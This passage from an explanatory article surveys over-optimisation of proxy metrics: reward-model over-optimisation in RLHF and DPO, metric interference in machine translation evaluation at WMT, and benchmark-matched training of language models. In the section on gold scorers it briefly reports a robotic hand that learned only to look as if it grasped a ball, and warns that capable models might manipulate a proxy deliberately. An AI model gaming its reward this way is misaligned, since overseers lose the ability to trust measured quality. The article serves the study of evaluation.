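Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference methods*, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjust the language model so that it gives preferred answers a higher probability relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs with these methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with three such methods, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. The win rate rose with KL and then fell. In many of the runs with loose constraints, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve from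 2022 fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

Their explanation is that the training loss depends only on answers that appear in the preference data. Imagine three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset in which one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. A model that gives A and B a probability of one half each reaches this minimum, and so does a model that gives almost all the probability to C, an answer no one has judged, and splits the rest equally between A and B.

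### Dilution and destruction

In the 64-sample example, optimisation wastes most of its effort but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues prove a general version. If the proxy is U = V + X, where quality V and error X are independent and normal, then the expected quality of an answer rises with its proxy score at the rate

Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

The error only dilutes the gain, so something else must be making their own gold curves turn downwards.

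One candidate is an error with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with normal tails, which drop so fast that an answer with a very high proxy score probably combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error, because a value of either one large enough to produce that score alone would be extraordinarily rare. With heavy tails, one extreme value is the more likely explanation. If the error has the heavier tail, that value is nearly always the error, and strong selection on the proxy yields answers no better than average.

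Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that limiting KL does not prevent this. Suppose a model produces outputs with an error above some large t a fraction c/t of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by about c or more, at a cost in KL of at most about

(c/t) · ln[1 / P(X > t)]

For a normal error the logarithm grows like t², so the trick requires a larger KL divergence as t increases. For a heavy-tailed error the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence shrinks towards zero. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, then producing errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average proxy score with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand adds the same 15 points with about 0.002 nats, and quality hardly changes in either case.

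By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has light tails and is independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound. They found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. A model that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A better search might still find a text with a more extreme reward.

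If real reward models have light tails, the decline in gold reward probably comes from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a simple case. Quality is standard normal. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for ordinary answers (quality between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. An answer with a proxy score of 4 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a large error. Its expected quality is about 0.3, compared with about 0.9 for an answer with a score of 2. At much higher scores, expected quality slowly recovers but never passes 1.

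Gao and colleagues suggest how a dependence of this kind could arise in language models. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will push the model to lengths where that is no longer true.

Over-optimisation can also occur without random error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the true and proxy rewards each increase in a fixed direction across it.

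In an invented two-dimensional example, a writer has one hour to divide between checking facts (x hours) and adding detail (y hours). True quality is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, so both rise with either activity. Starting from zero, the steepest way to increase the proxy is to add two minutes of detail for each minute of checking. The hour runs out at 20 minutes of checking and 40 of detail, when quality is 1.33 and the proxy is 1.67. After that, the writer can raise the proxy only by replacing checking with detail. Spending the whole hour on detail raises the proxy to 2 but lowers quality to 1.

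Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments on four kinds of small simulated environment. The rate depends on how they drew the pairs of rewards, and it isn't an estimate for language models. Drops were less likely when the two rewards pointed in similar directions.

### Fairer comparisons between optimised systems

One remedy, which Tafvizi and colleagues used for the census models, is to score with a measure on which no competitor was tuned. A 2020 summarisation experiment used human judges for this. It compared summaries optimised for two proxies: ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, and a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. The judges preferred the summaries optimised for the reward model. Scoring both systems by ROUGE would have favoured the one tuned on it. Human judgement was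 not neutral either, since the reward model was trained to predict it, but it was the nearest thing to true quality here, so a system deserved credit for matching it. The same choice between metric and judge comes up when translation systems select their output with an automatic metric.

A second automatic metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. In the 64-sample example, let r be the correlation between the two metrics across the weak model's answers. Selecting the best of 64 samples on the first metric then raises the weak model's average on the second to 2.34r. If the two metrics are related only through quality, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with it, r is 0.09 and the weak model scores 0.21. The strong model, whose mean is 1 on this metric too, correctly wins. If r exceeds about 0.43, however, the weak model wins, even though nobody tuned it on the second metric.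 Two reward models trained on similar data could easily be that strongly correlated.

Another improvement is to compare whole curves of true quality as a function of KL. The table uses the best-of-n formula for two invented proxies applied to the same starting model. The first proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the second has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

| KL (nats) | Gain with first proxy | Gain with second proxy |
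|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The first proxy looks better at 1 nat, and the second looks better at 9 nats. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in practice when they added a penalty for long summaries to one of their methods. The penalised model did worse than the standard one at low KL, although it won more often once they corrected for length.

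An evaluator can estimate expected quality under best-of-n for every n up to N from a single pool of N answers. The evaluator first ranks the answers by proxy score from worst (1) to best (N). The answer at rank i has the highest proxy score in a randomly chosen group of n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected quality for that n. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used this method.

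A developer also has to decide which point on the curve to release, and choosing it by the final metric fits the system to that metric. Suppose one team saves 20 equally good checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training), another saves 5 of the same quality, and each test score has an independent standard error of one point. On average, the highest-scoring of the 20 will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of the 5 about 1.2, so the first team will lead by about 0.7 points through selection alone.

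Aouad and colleagues used the gold scorer to choose the best n on the same prompts they used to report the peak, so their peaks are probably slightly too high. This has little effect on the shape of their curve, but a comparison between products should not choose n and report scores on the same prompts.

It is less clear what to use instead. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted win rate among models of the same size. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in their setting, which is far simpler than a language model. The practical option is to choose the checkpoint with a separate set of prompts and human judgements that is never used for the ranking.

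### What KL and a gold scorer leave out

KL measures distance from a starting point, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation when the models being compared had different starting points. In the 64-sample example, the strong model has a KL of zero and the weak one has a KL of 3.17 nats, but we can't tell from these values which model gives better answers. Gao and colleagues' curves start at zero for every model by definition, which also hides differences in starting quality. Their larger language model gained less but was still better. A comparison across models therefore has to plot the level of true quality, not the gain.

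Even from the same starting model, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimise the proxy. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality fell. KL can also grow large without the model getting better or worse, for instance if it switches from British to American spelling in every answer. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, a comparison that works for models that share a proxy.

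The gold scorer is itself a model, and the proxies in these experiments were trained directly on its labels. A real proxy is trained on people's choices, which can differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

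## Machine translation experiments: testing a system with the metric that tuned it

Developers of machine translation use automatic metrics to build their systems as well as to score them, and professional translators regularly grade many of the same systems by hand. The field therefore shows what happens with metrics that people really use, judged against real human opinion. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, define *metric interference* as the use of the same metric, or a related one, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. An ordinary evaluation computes

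q = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the source text, h(x) is the system's translation, r is a human reference translation and M is the metric. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′, which is either M or a relative of it:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect if it affects the model's parameters, for instance because it was used to select training data.

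### Word-overlap metrics and learned metrics

The older metrics measure overlap with the reference. BLEU counts how many of the translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises translations that are too short. chrF makes a similar count with short sequences of characters, and also measures how much of the reference the translation covers. Both can give a correct translation a lower score because it uses different words from the reference.

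Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. COMET takes the source, the translation and the reference as input, while BLEURT takes only the translation and the reference. MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better. Some, such as COMETKiwi, need no reference, and xCOMET and MetricX work with or without one. Learned metrics usually agree with human ratings better than word-overlap metrics do. But most of them have similar architectures and training data, so they may make similar mistakes.

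### Training data chosen by a metric

Pombal and colleagues first tested indirect interference. They drew four training sets of 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million translated examples. They chose one set at random and filled each of the others with the examples that one metric (COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX) scored highest. They then trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on each set. The filtered sets overlapped very little, with no two sharing more than about 3% of their combined examples. The table gives the English-to-Chinese results, using the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX.

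| Training data | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| Chosen by COMETKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each model has the best score on the metric used to select its data. All three beat the random baseline on all three learned metrics, so filtering probably helped, but the table doesn't establish which filter is best.

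The results for other translation directions are less consistent. From English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, the COMETKiwi-filtered model beat the models filtered by xCOMET and MetricX, even on the reference-free scores that had selected their data. From German to English, those two models did worse on their own metrics than the model trained on random data. In this experiment, filtering data with a metric does give a model an advantage on that metric, but a difference in training data quality can easily outweigh it.

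### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Direct interference is stronger. It usually comes from *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, a way of choosing one translation from a pool of candidates. Unlike best-of-n selection, which scores each answer separately, MBR compares the candidates with each other. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It samples n different translations of the source text.
2. It takes one of them and scores it with the metric, using another candidate in place of the human reference.
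3. It repeats this with every other candidate as the stand-in reference, and averages the scores.
4. It does the same for all n candidates and outputs the one with the highest average.

As a formula, the chosen translation is

h* = argmax over h of [1/(n − 1)] Σ M(x, h, h′)

where the sum runs over the other candidates h′. "Risk" means expected loss, here the expected shortfall in the metric if the true reference is equally likely to be any of the other candidates.

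Suppose a system samples translations A, B and C. The metric scores the similarity of A and B at 0.8, A and C at 0.7, and B and C at 0.4, whichever translation in the pair is treated as the reference. A averages 0.75, B 0.60 and C 0.55, so the system outputs A. Without seeing the human reference, it has picked the translation closest to the plausible alternatives by this metric. If the human reference resembles those alternatives, A will also score well against it on the same metric.

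Pombal and colleagues applied MBR to Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation, with 20 candidates per source text. Their baseline was *greedy decoding*, which builds one translation by picking the most probable next token at each step. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model.

| System | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | chrF |
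|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| 7B, selected by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| 7B, selected by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |
| 70B, greedy | 87.32 | 72.90 | 81.22 | 43.66 |
| 70B, selected by COMET | 88.53 | 72.91 | 82.05 | 40.05 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised COMET by more than a point and lowered chrF by about three and a half points. Selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT and slightly lowered COMET. Word-overlap metrics were poor selectors. Selecting by BLEU lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 44.34, though BLEU rose to 45.49 with 50 candidates.

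When its translations are selected by COMET, the 7B model scores 88.38 on COMET, compared with 87.32 for the 70B model with greedy decoding. It also leads on COMETKiwi and on both versions of xCOMET and MetricX, giving it six of the nine metrics, but trails on BLEURT, BLEU and chrF. When both models select by COMET from 20 candidates, the 70B model leads on eight metrics and ties on the other. A fair comparison requires the same number of candidates for both models, because the 7B model with 50 candidates scores 88.72 on COMET, higher than the 70B model with 20.

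These scores don't prove that the 7B model with selection is worse than the greedy 70B model. The two models perform almost equally without selection, and in other studies people have preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Selection may bring a real improvement, but the metric used for selection can't show how large it is.

### A real improvement beside a metric-driven one

To isolate the distortion, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways to improve on the greedy 7B model. One was to switch to the greedy 70B model, which involves no metric, and the other was to keep the 7B model and select its translations with COMET. For each test segment, they recorded how much the COMET and chrF scores changed with each method.

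COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments when the larger model replaced the smaller one, but on only about 63% when COMET selected the translations. With COMET selection, COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third of segments. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Earlier research on ordinary systems found that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time when the gap is that large. Pombal and colleagues say that this relationship between score gap and human preference no longer holds once COMET has selected the translations.

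chrF is a weak judge of quality, so they ran a similar comparison with human scores. It used English-to-Chinese translations from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions between systems. GPT-4, the system that human judges had ranked highest in that language pair, took the role of the improvement without interference. The other role went to Tower-v2 70B with COMET selection. Measured against four systems that had not used COMET, Tower's gains in COMET were again too large for its gains in human score. This comparison is less controlled, because GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than their use of COMET, but it does tie the distortion to human judgement.

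### Why changing the metric may not be enough

The usual advice is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. This fails if the two metrics share too many errors, as in the 64-sample example. Pombal and colleagues tested the advice by selecting translations with BLEURT and scoring them with COMET. At the segment level, BLEURT selection distorted COMET scores in a similar way to COMET selection, but less strongly. The distortion is hard to see in the averages for English to Chinese, where BLEURT selection slightly lowered COMET. In the other three directions, selecting with either metric raised the averages of both.

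A high overall correlation between two metrics doesn't show whether they share errors or both track quality. Across the English-to-Chinese translations, COMET's rank correlation was 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.69 with the reference-based MetricX and 0.67 with chrF. Yet selecting with COMET improved the MetricX score and lowered the chrF score. An evaluator has to check how the second metric's scores change when a system optimises the first.

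Language-model judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 and InstructScore to select Chinese-to-English translations. Selecting with Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 and also improved the InstructScore result, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore produced the same pattern. An evaluator who tested each system with the other judge would have concluded that both were better than the baseline.

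Word-overlap metrics are not neutral either. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that they may be biased against systems tuned on learned metrics, perhaps because those systems drift towards good translations that share fewer words with the reference. Word-overlap scores also depend heavily on the reference being correct. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems before and after swapping names in the references. The order changed for 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, and for two or three pairs under large versions of xCOMET and MetricX. When the references were instead in the wrong language, the chrF ranking hardly changed, while the rankings under the learned metrics shifted.

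### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST. It relies on the stable relationship between metrics on ordinary translations, which interference disturbs. A translation's COMET score should be roughly what ordinary translations with the same scores on chrF, MetricX and other metrics receive.

The evaluator first collects translations from a system that used no metric and scores them with COMET and several other metrics. The evaluator then trains a regression model, without human ratings, to predict the COMET score from the other scores. For a system that used COMET to select its output, the evaluator replaces the real COMET scores with the regression's predictions. Applying the same procedure to every competitor gives a ranking. In the main experiment, the regression was a random forest with 1,000 trees, trained on translations that Tower-v2 produced with greedy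 decoding, and its inputs were chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.

WMT24 provided a suitable test because Tower-v2 with COMET selection had come first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not with human judges. Pombal and colleagues compared each method's ranking with the human one by *soft pairwise accuracy*. For two systems i and j, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value p_h for the hypothesis that i is better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives p_m. The pair earns

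1 − |p_h − p_m|

and the accuracy is the average over all pairs. If people give p = 0.02 and the metric gives 0.01, the pair earns 0.99. A metric that confidently favours the other system, with p = 0.98, earns 0.04. The method thus penalises false confidence as well as a wrong order.

One competing method was AutoRank, the conference's own, which rescales several metrics and averages them for each system. Pombal and colleagues also tried a version that rescales scores segment by segment. The table covers only pairs that include Tower-v2, and the last column includes only its pairs with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

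| Method | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank by segment | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST has the highest value in both columns, but it leads the uncorrected metric by only 0.0001 in the first and 0.007 in the second, and the second column is based on only 32 pairs of systems. Results also vary by language. With all opponents included, the correction did better than COMET from English to Japanese (0.60 against 0.55) but worse from English to Ukrainian (0.72 against 0.81). Uncorrected COMET did about as well as xCOMET, MetricX or AutoRank, so replacing it with other metrics would not have helped in this test.

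The best variant reached an accuracy of 0.8656, compared with 0.8340 for AutoRank with the same metrics. The variant used only reference-based metrics as inputs and learned from all the other systems in the competition. This margin is more useful, but Pombal and colleagues found the variant by trying many on the same test data, which tends to inflate the best score. With only word-overlap metrics as inputs, accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.65.

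The correction also has limits that better tuning won't remove. The evaluator must know which metric a developer used and have translations from systems that didn't use it. Scores on the input metrics may also be inflated, since interference spreads to related metrics. Pombal and colleagues tested the correction on only one metric and one system affected by interference, mainly because few data sets combine human ratings with a record of how each system used metrics.

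### Two rankings of the same systems

The 2025 edition of the conference, WMT25, shows interference at a larger scale. Its general translation task covered 60 systems, 36 from participating teams. The organisers first released an automatic ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs with a metric, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

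The organisers had tried to reduce the bias by combining different kinds of metric. For most language pairs, AutoRank used two language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using the GEMBA prompt), the learned metrics MetricX and xCOMET, and the reference-free COMETKiwi. For each metric, they subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile, so that a few very bad systems could not push the other systems' scores into a narrow range. They then averaged the results and rescaled them from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst.

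Professional translators and other bilingual annotators then graded a subset of the systems in 16 language pairs. In 14 of these, they marked each error as minor or major and gave every segment a score from 0 to 100. In the other two, they marked and classified errors, and a formula turned these into penalties. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports both rankings. The table compares translations from English by Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

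| Target language | AutoRank, Shy | AutoRank, Gemini | Human score, Shy | Human score, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The human scores put Gemini ahead of it in 14 of the 16 pairs, so their order reversed in 13. In one of those 13, English to Italian, the human scores were too close to separate the two systems.

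Kocmi and colleagues say that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training "may" explain the discrepancy. Its developers used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined a larger version of xCOMET with the GEMBA prompt run on a different language model, DeepSeek V3. Both were similar, but not identical, to metrics in AutoRank. Other systems that had used metrics in training or reranking also fell in the human ranking. This evidence comes from observing finished systems, not from an experiment.

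The scores behind AutoRank support their explanation in part. In nine pairs from English, including Czech, Russian and Japanese, MetricX and xCOMET both scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while GPT-4.1 as judge scored Gemini higher. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 in eight of the nine. Command A scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher only for Estonian, Icelandic and Serbian, three languages for which Command A's developers had not optimised it. So one of the five metrics, GPT-4.1, largely matched the human order, but the average of the five did not show this. Kocmi and colleagues had noted this weakness in the preliminary ranking: scores from learned metrics often correlate strongly, so adding more of them brings little independent evidence.

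Reversals can also have causes other than interference. Many systems asked for Egyptian Arabic wrote Modern Standard Arabic, which most of the metrics could not detect but annotators marked down severely. For Maasai, the organisers used only a variant of chrF. It ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but annotators gave that system 4.8 out of 100 and Gemini 9.8. Neither system is usable for Maasai, and nothing in the findings suggests that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it on chrF.

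Although Shy-hunyuan-MT was tuned on metrics, it was the best system in the human ranking for 10 language pairs among those with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Command A separates the two effects a little better because it entered both in its ordinary form and as CommandA-WMT, which starts from the same model but adds preference training, extra reasoning and MBR. Excluding Maasai, annotators graded both versions in seven language pairs. AutoRank favoured the tuned version in all seven, and the annotators favoured it in five. The tuned version's human score was much higher from English to Czech (82.6 against 76.4), slightly lower from Czech to German (85.6 against 86.8), and much lower for Egyptian Arabic (34.6 against 74.0).

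### How far human scores settle the ranking

Human evaluation is the best evidence available about these systems, but automatic metrics influenced which systems received it. The organisers could not grade every system, so they used AutoRank to choose around 18 per language pair, taking the eight best smaller open systems first. Any system left out kept its AutoRank position as its official result. A good system that had not been tuned on the metrics could therefore miss the human evaluation because tuned systems ranked above it.

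Annotators also disagree. For each language, all annotators graded the same set of translations, and Kocmi and colleagues calculated how well their scores correlated. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.69 for Icelandic, but only 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. English to Czech and Czech to German each had a single annotator, so agreement can't be measured. Averaging roughly 400 scores per system removes much of the random disagreement, so a low correlation does not make a ranking worthless, but averaging does not remove preferences or mistakes that the annotators share.

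A second look at the Serbian scores uncovered such a mistake. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Some annotators had marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error without looking for actual mistakes, and their scores ranged from 10 to 90. A translation researcher then re-graded 40 documents from nine sources. Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation stayed near the top, but the order below them was less certain. Claude 4 had led UvA-MT by 90.0 to 76.2 in the official ranking, but the two were about equal in the second grading. This was partly because UvA-MT had written almost everything in Latin script.

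Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In the other nine, the human translations may have contained errors, or the annotators may have preferred the style of the machine translations. Counting errors can also bias the grading toward literary translations that are correct but flat. In the Serbian re-grading, the researcher also marked passages that were unusually natural. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at 5.67% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translator.

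*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate all systems in the 2026 edition, without using automatic metrics to drop any. WMT (2026) planned to make this affordable by sampling weaker systems less often as the evaluation proceeds.

In its task for testing metrics, WMT also now supplies references that are machine translations, either edited by people or selected and reviewed automatically. This could introduce a new form of the problem, because a metric that measures similarity to an edited translation may favour the system that produced the original. Even without references, a judge's rankings may depend strongly on whether a translation was edited from machine output or written from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language-model judge to rank the entries before any human scores were available.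 Human-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, while those written by people from scratch averaged 13.3.

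## Fine-tuning experiments: giving every model the same preparation

The translation researchers left the systems as they were and tried to correct the scores. Researchers working on language models have instead kept the metric and given every model the same training for the test before comparing them. This extra training is worthwhile only if unequal preparation can cause the wrong model to rank first.

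### Pretraining data matched to a benchmark

Researchers at Apple produced such a reversal under controlled conditions in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They wanted to see what happens when developers openly choose pretraining text to suit a benchmark. Their method, called BETR, has three steps:

1. A neural network turns benchmark examples and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
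2. For each benchmark example, the researchers rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it reaches for any example.
3. A small classifier learns to recognise the high-scoring documents and then rates the whole pool, which holds 24 trillion tokens. The language model trains on text from the top tenth.

The researchers applied BETR to two groups of benchmarks: "Core", which contains ten standard tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning), and "Noncore", which contains 39 others. For comparison, they used DCLM-Baseline, an established filter that keeps web pages resembling popular Reddit explanations and answers to instructions. Each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

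| Pretraining data | Core average | Noncore average |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model matched to Core ranks first on Core and last on Noncore. All three models have the same size, the same amount of training and the same source of web text, so the reversal comes from the choice of documents. The same reversal appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a second pool of text.

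The researchers chose the data for the model that scored 46.4 to suit the Noncore tests, so comparing 44.2 with 46.3 is fairer. Even that comparison may favor DCLM-Baseline, because the Noncore tests come from a suite assembled by the developers of its filter, who chose the filter by trying out candidates on benchmarks. Part of the 2.1-point gap could therefore come from DCLM-Baseline's own fit to the tests.

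Leaked answers do not explain the gains on Core. In shorter training runs, the Core average was 62.3 when the researchers matched documents to the benchmarks' training questions and 62.4 when they used the test questions themselves. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

They also trained ten models, each on data matched to one Core benchmark. Each model came first or tied for first on its own benchmark. The model matched to HellaSwag scored 61.5 there but 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. The model matched to MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. Either benchmark alone would be a poor guide to which model was more capable.

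### Newer models against older ones

Developers of released models seldom publish enough about their data for anyone to measure how well it matches a test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore compared 56 base models by date, using the regression given earlier. Its coefficient θ is the lead of models trained after November 2023 over older ones with the same pretraining compute, which they estimated as

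C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The newer ones led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and by 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems with solutions. After three passes through the data, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Many older models that had scored no better than guessing gained ten points or more, while the newer ones gained comparatively little.

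Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, so this result is not just an effect of fine-tuning bringing every model to the same score. The regression also fitted better than before, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K.

Fine-tuning also changed the comparisons between particular families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at every level of compute, and all the Pythia models were no better than chance. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same curve. Pythia's developers had trained it on curated text that probably contained few exam-style questions, whereas Qwen 1.5's developers had deliberately included instruction data.

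Preparation also makes it possible to compare small models. Without it, their scores can't distinguish a better model from a worse one until they rise above chance. Older models tested without preparation scored above chance on MMLU only with about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute or more. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold was about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much.

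Holding training compute equal hides one improvement, which is getting the same performance from a smaller model. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters. The two are equal in the regression, but the smaller one is clearly better for a company that has to pay for every answer.

### Recreating the gap

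Because the regression cannot identify the cause of the lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the preparation themselves, in two experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers used only older models. They copied those with at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer model and fine-tuned the copies on the practice data for a single pass. At equal compute, the copies outscored the untouched older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than those between newer and older models. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the copies' advantage disappeared. This is the most direct test of the correction, because the researchers knew which models had the extra training and that it was the only difference between each copy and its original.

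They also checked how closely the fine-tuned older models resembled the newer ones. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score distinguished older from newer models with 73.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 examples reduced its accuracy to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The second experiment changed the format of the test questions. ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag normally use a *cloze* format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. In MMLU's format, the options are listed and the model picks one. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag in the cloze format, but when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led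 by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points, ignoring its direction.

| Comparison | Before identical fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
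| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the last two rows, since a model that had memorised ARC questions should have done better in the original format too. The reverse change, putting MMLU into the cloze format, shrank the newer models' lead to less than a point without any fine-tuning. Much of that lead seems to have come from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than additional knowledge of the subjects.

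### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If uneven preparation distorts each benchmark in its own way, equal preparation should make benchmarks agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings by *Kendall's tau*:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

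If one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, then five of the six pairs of models are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

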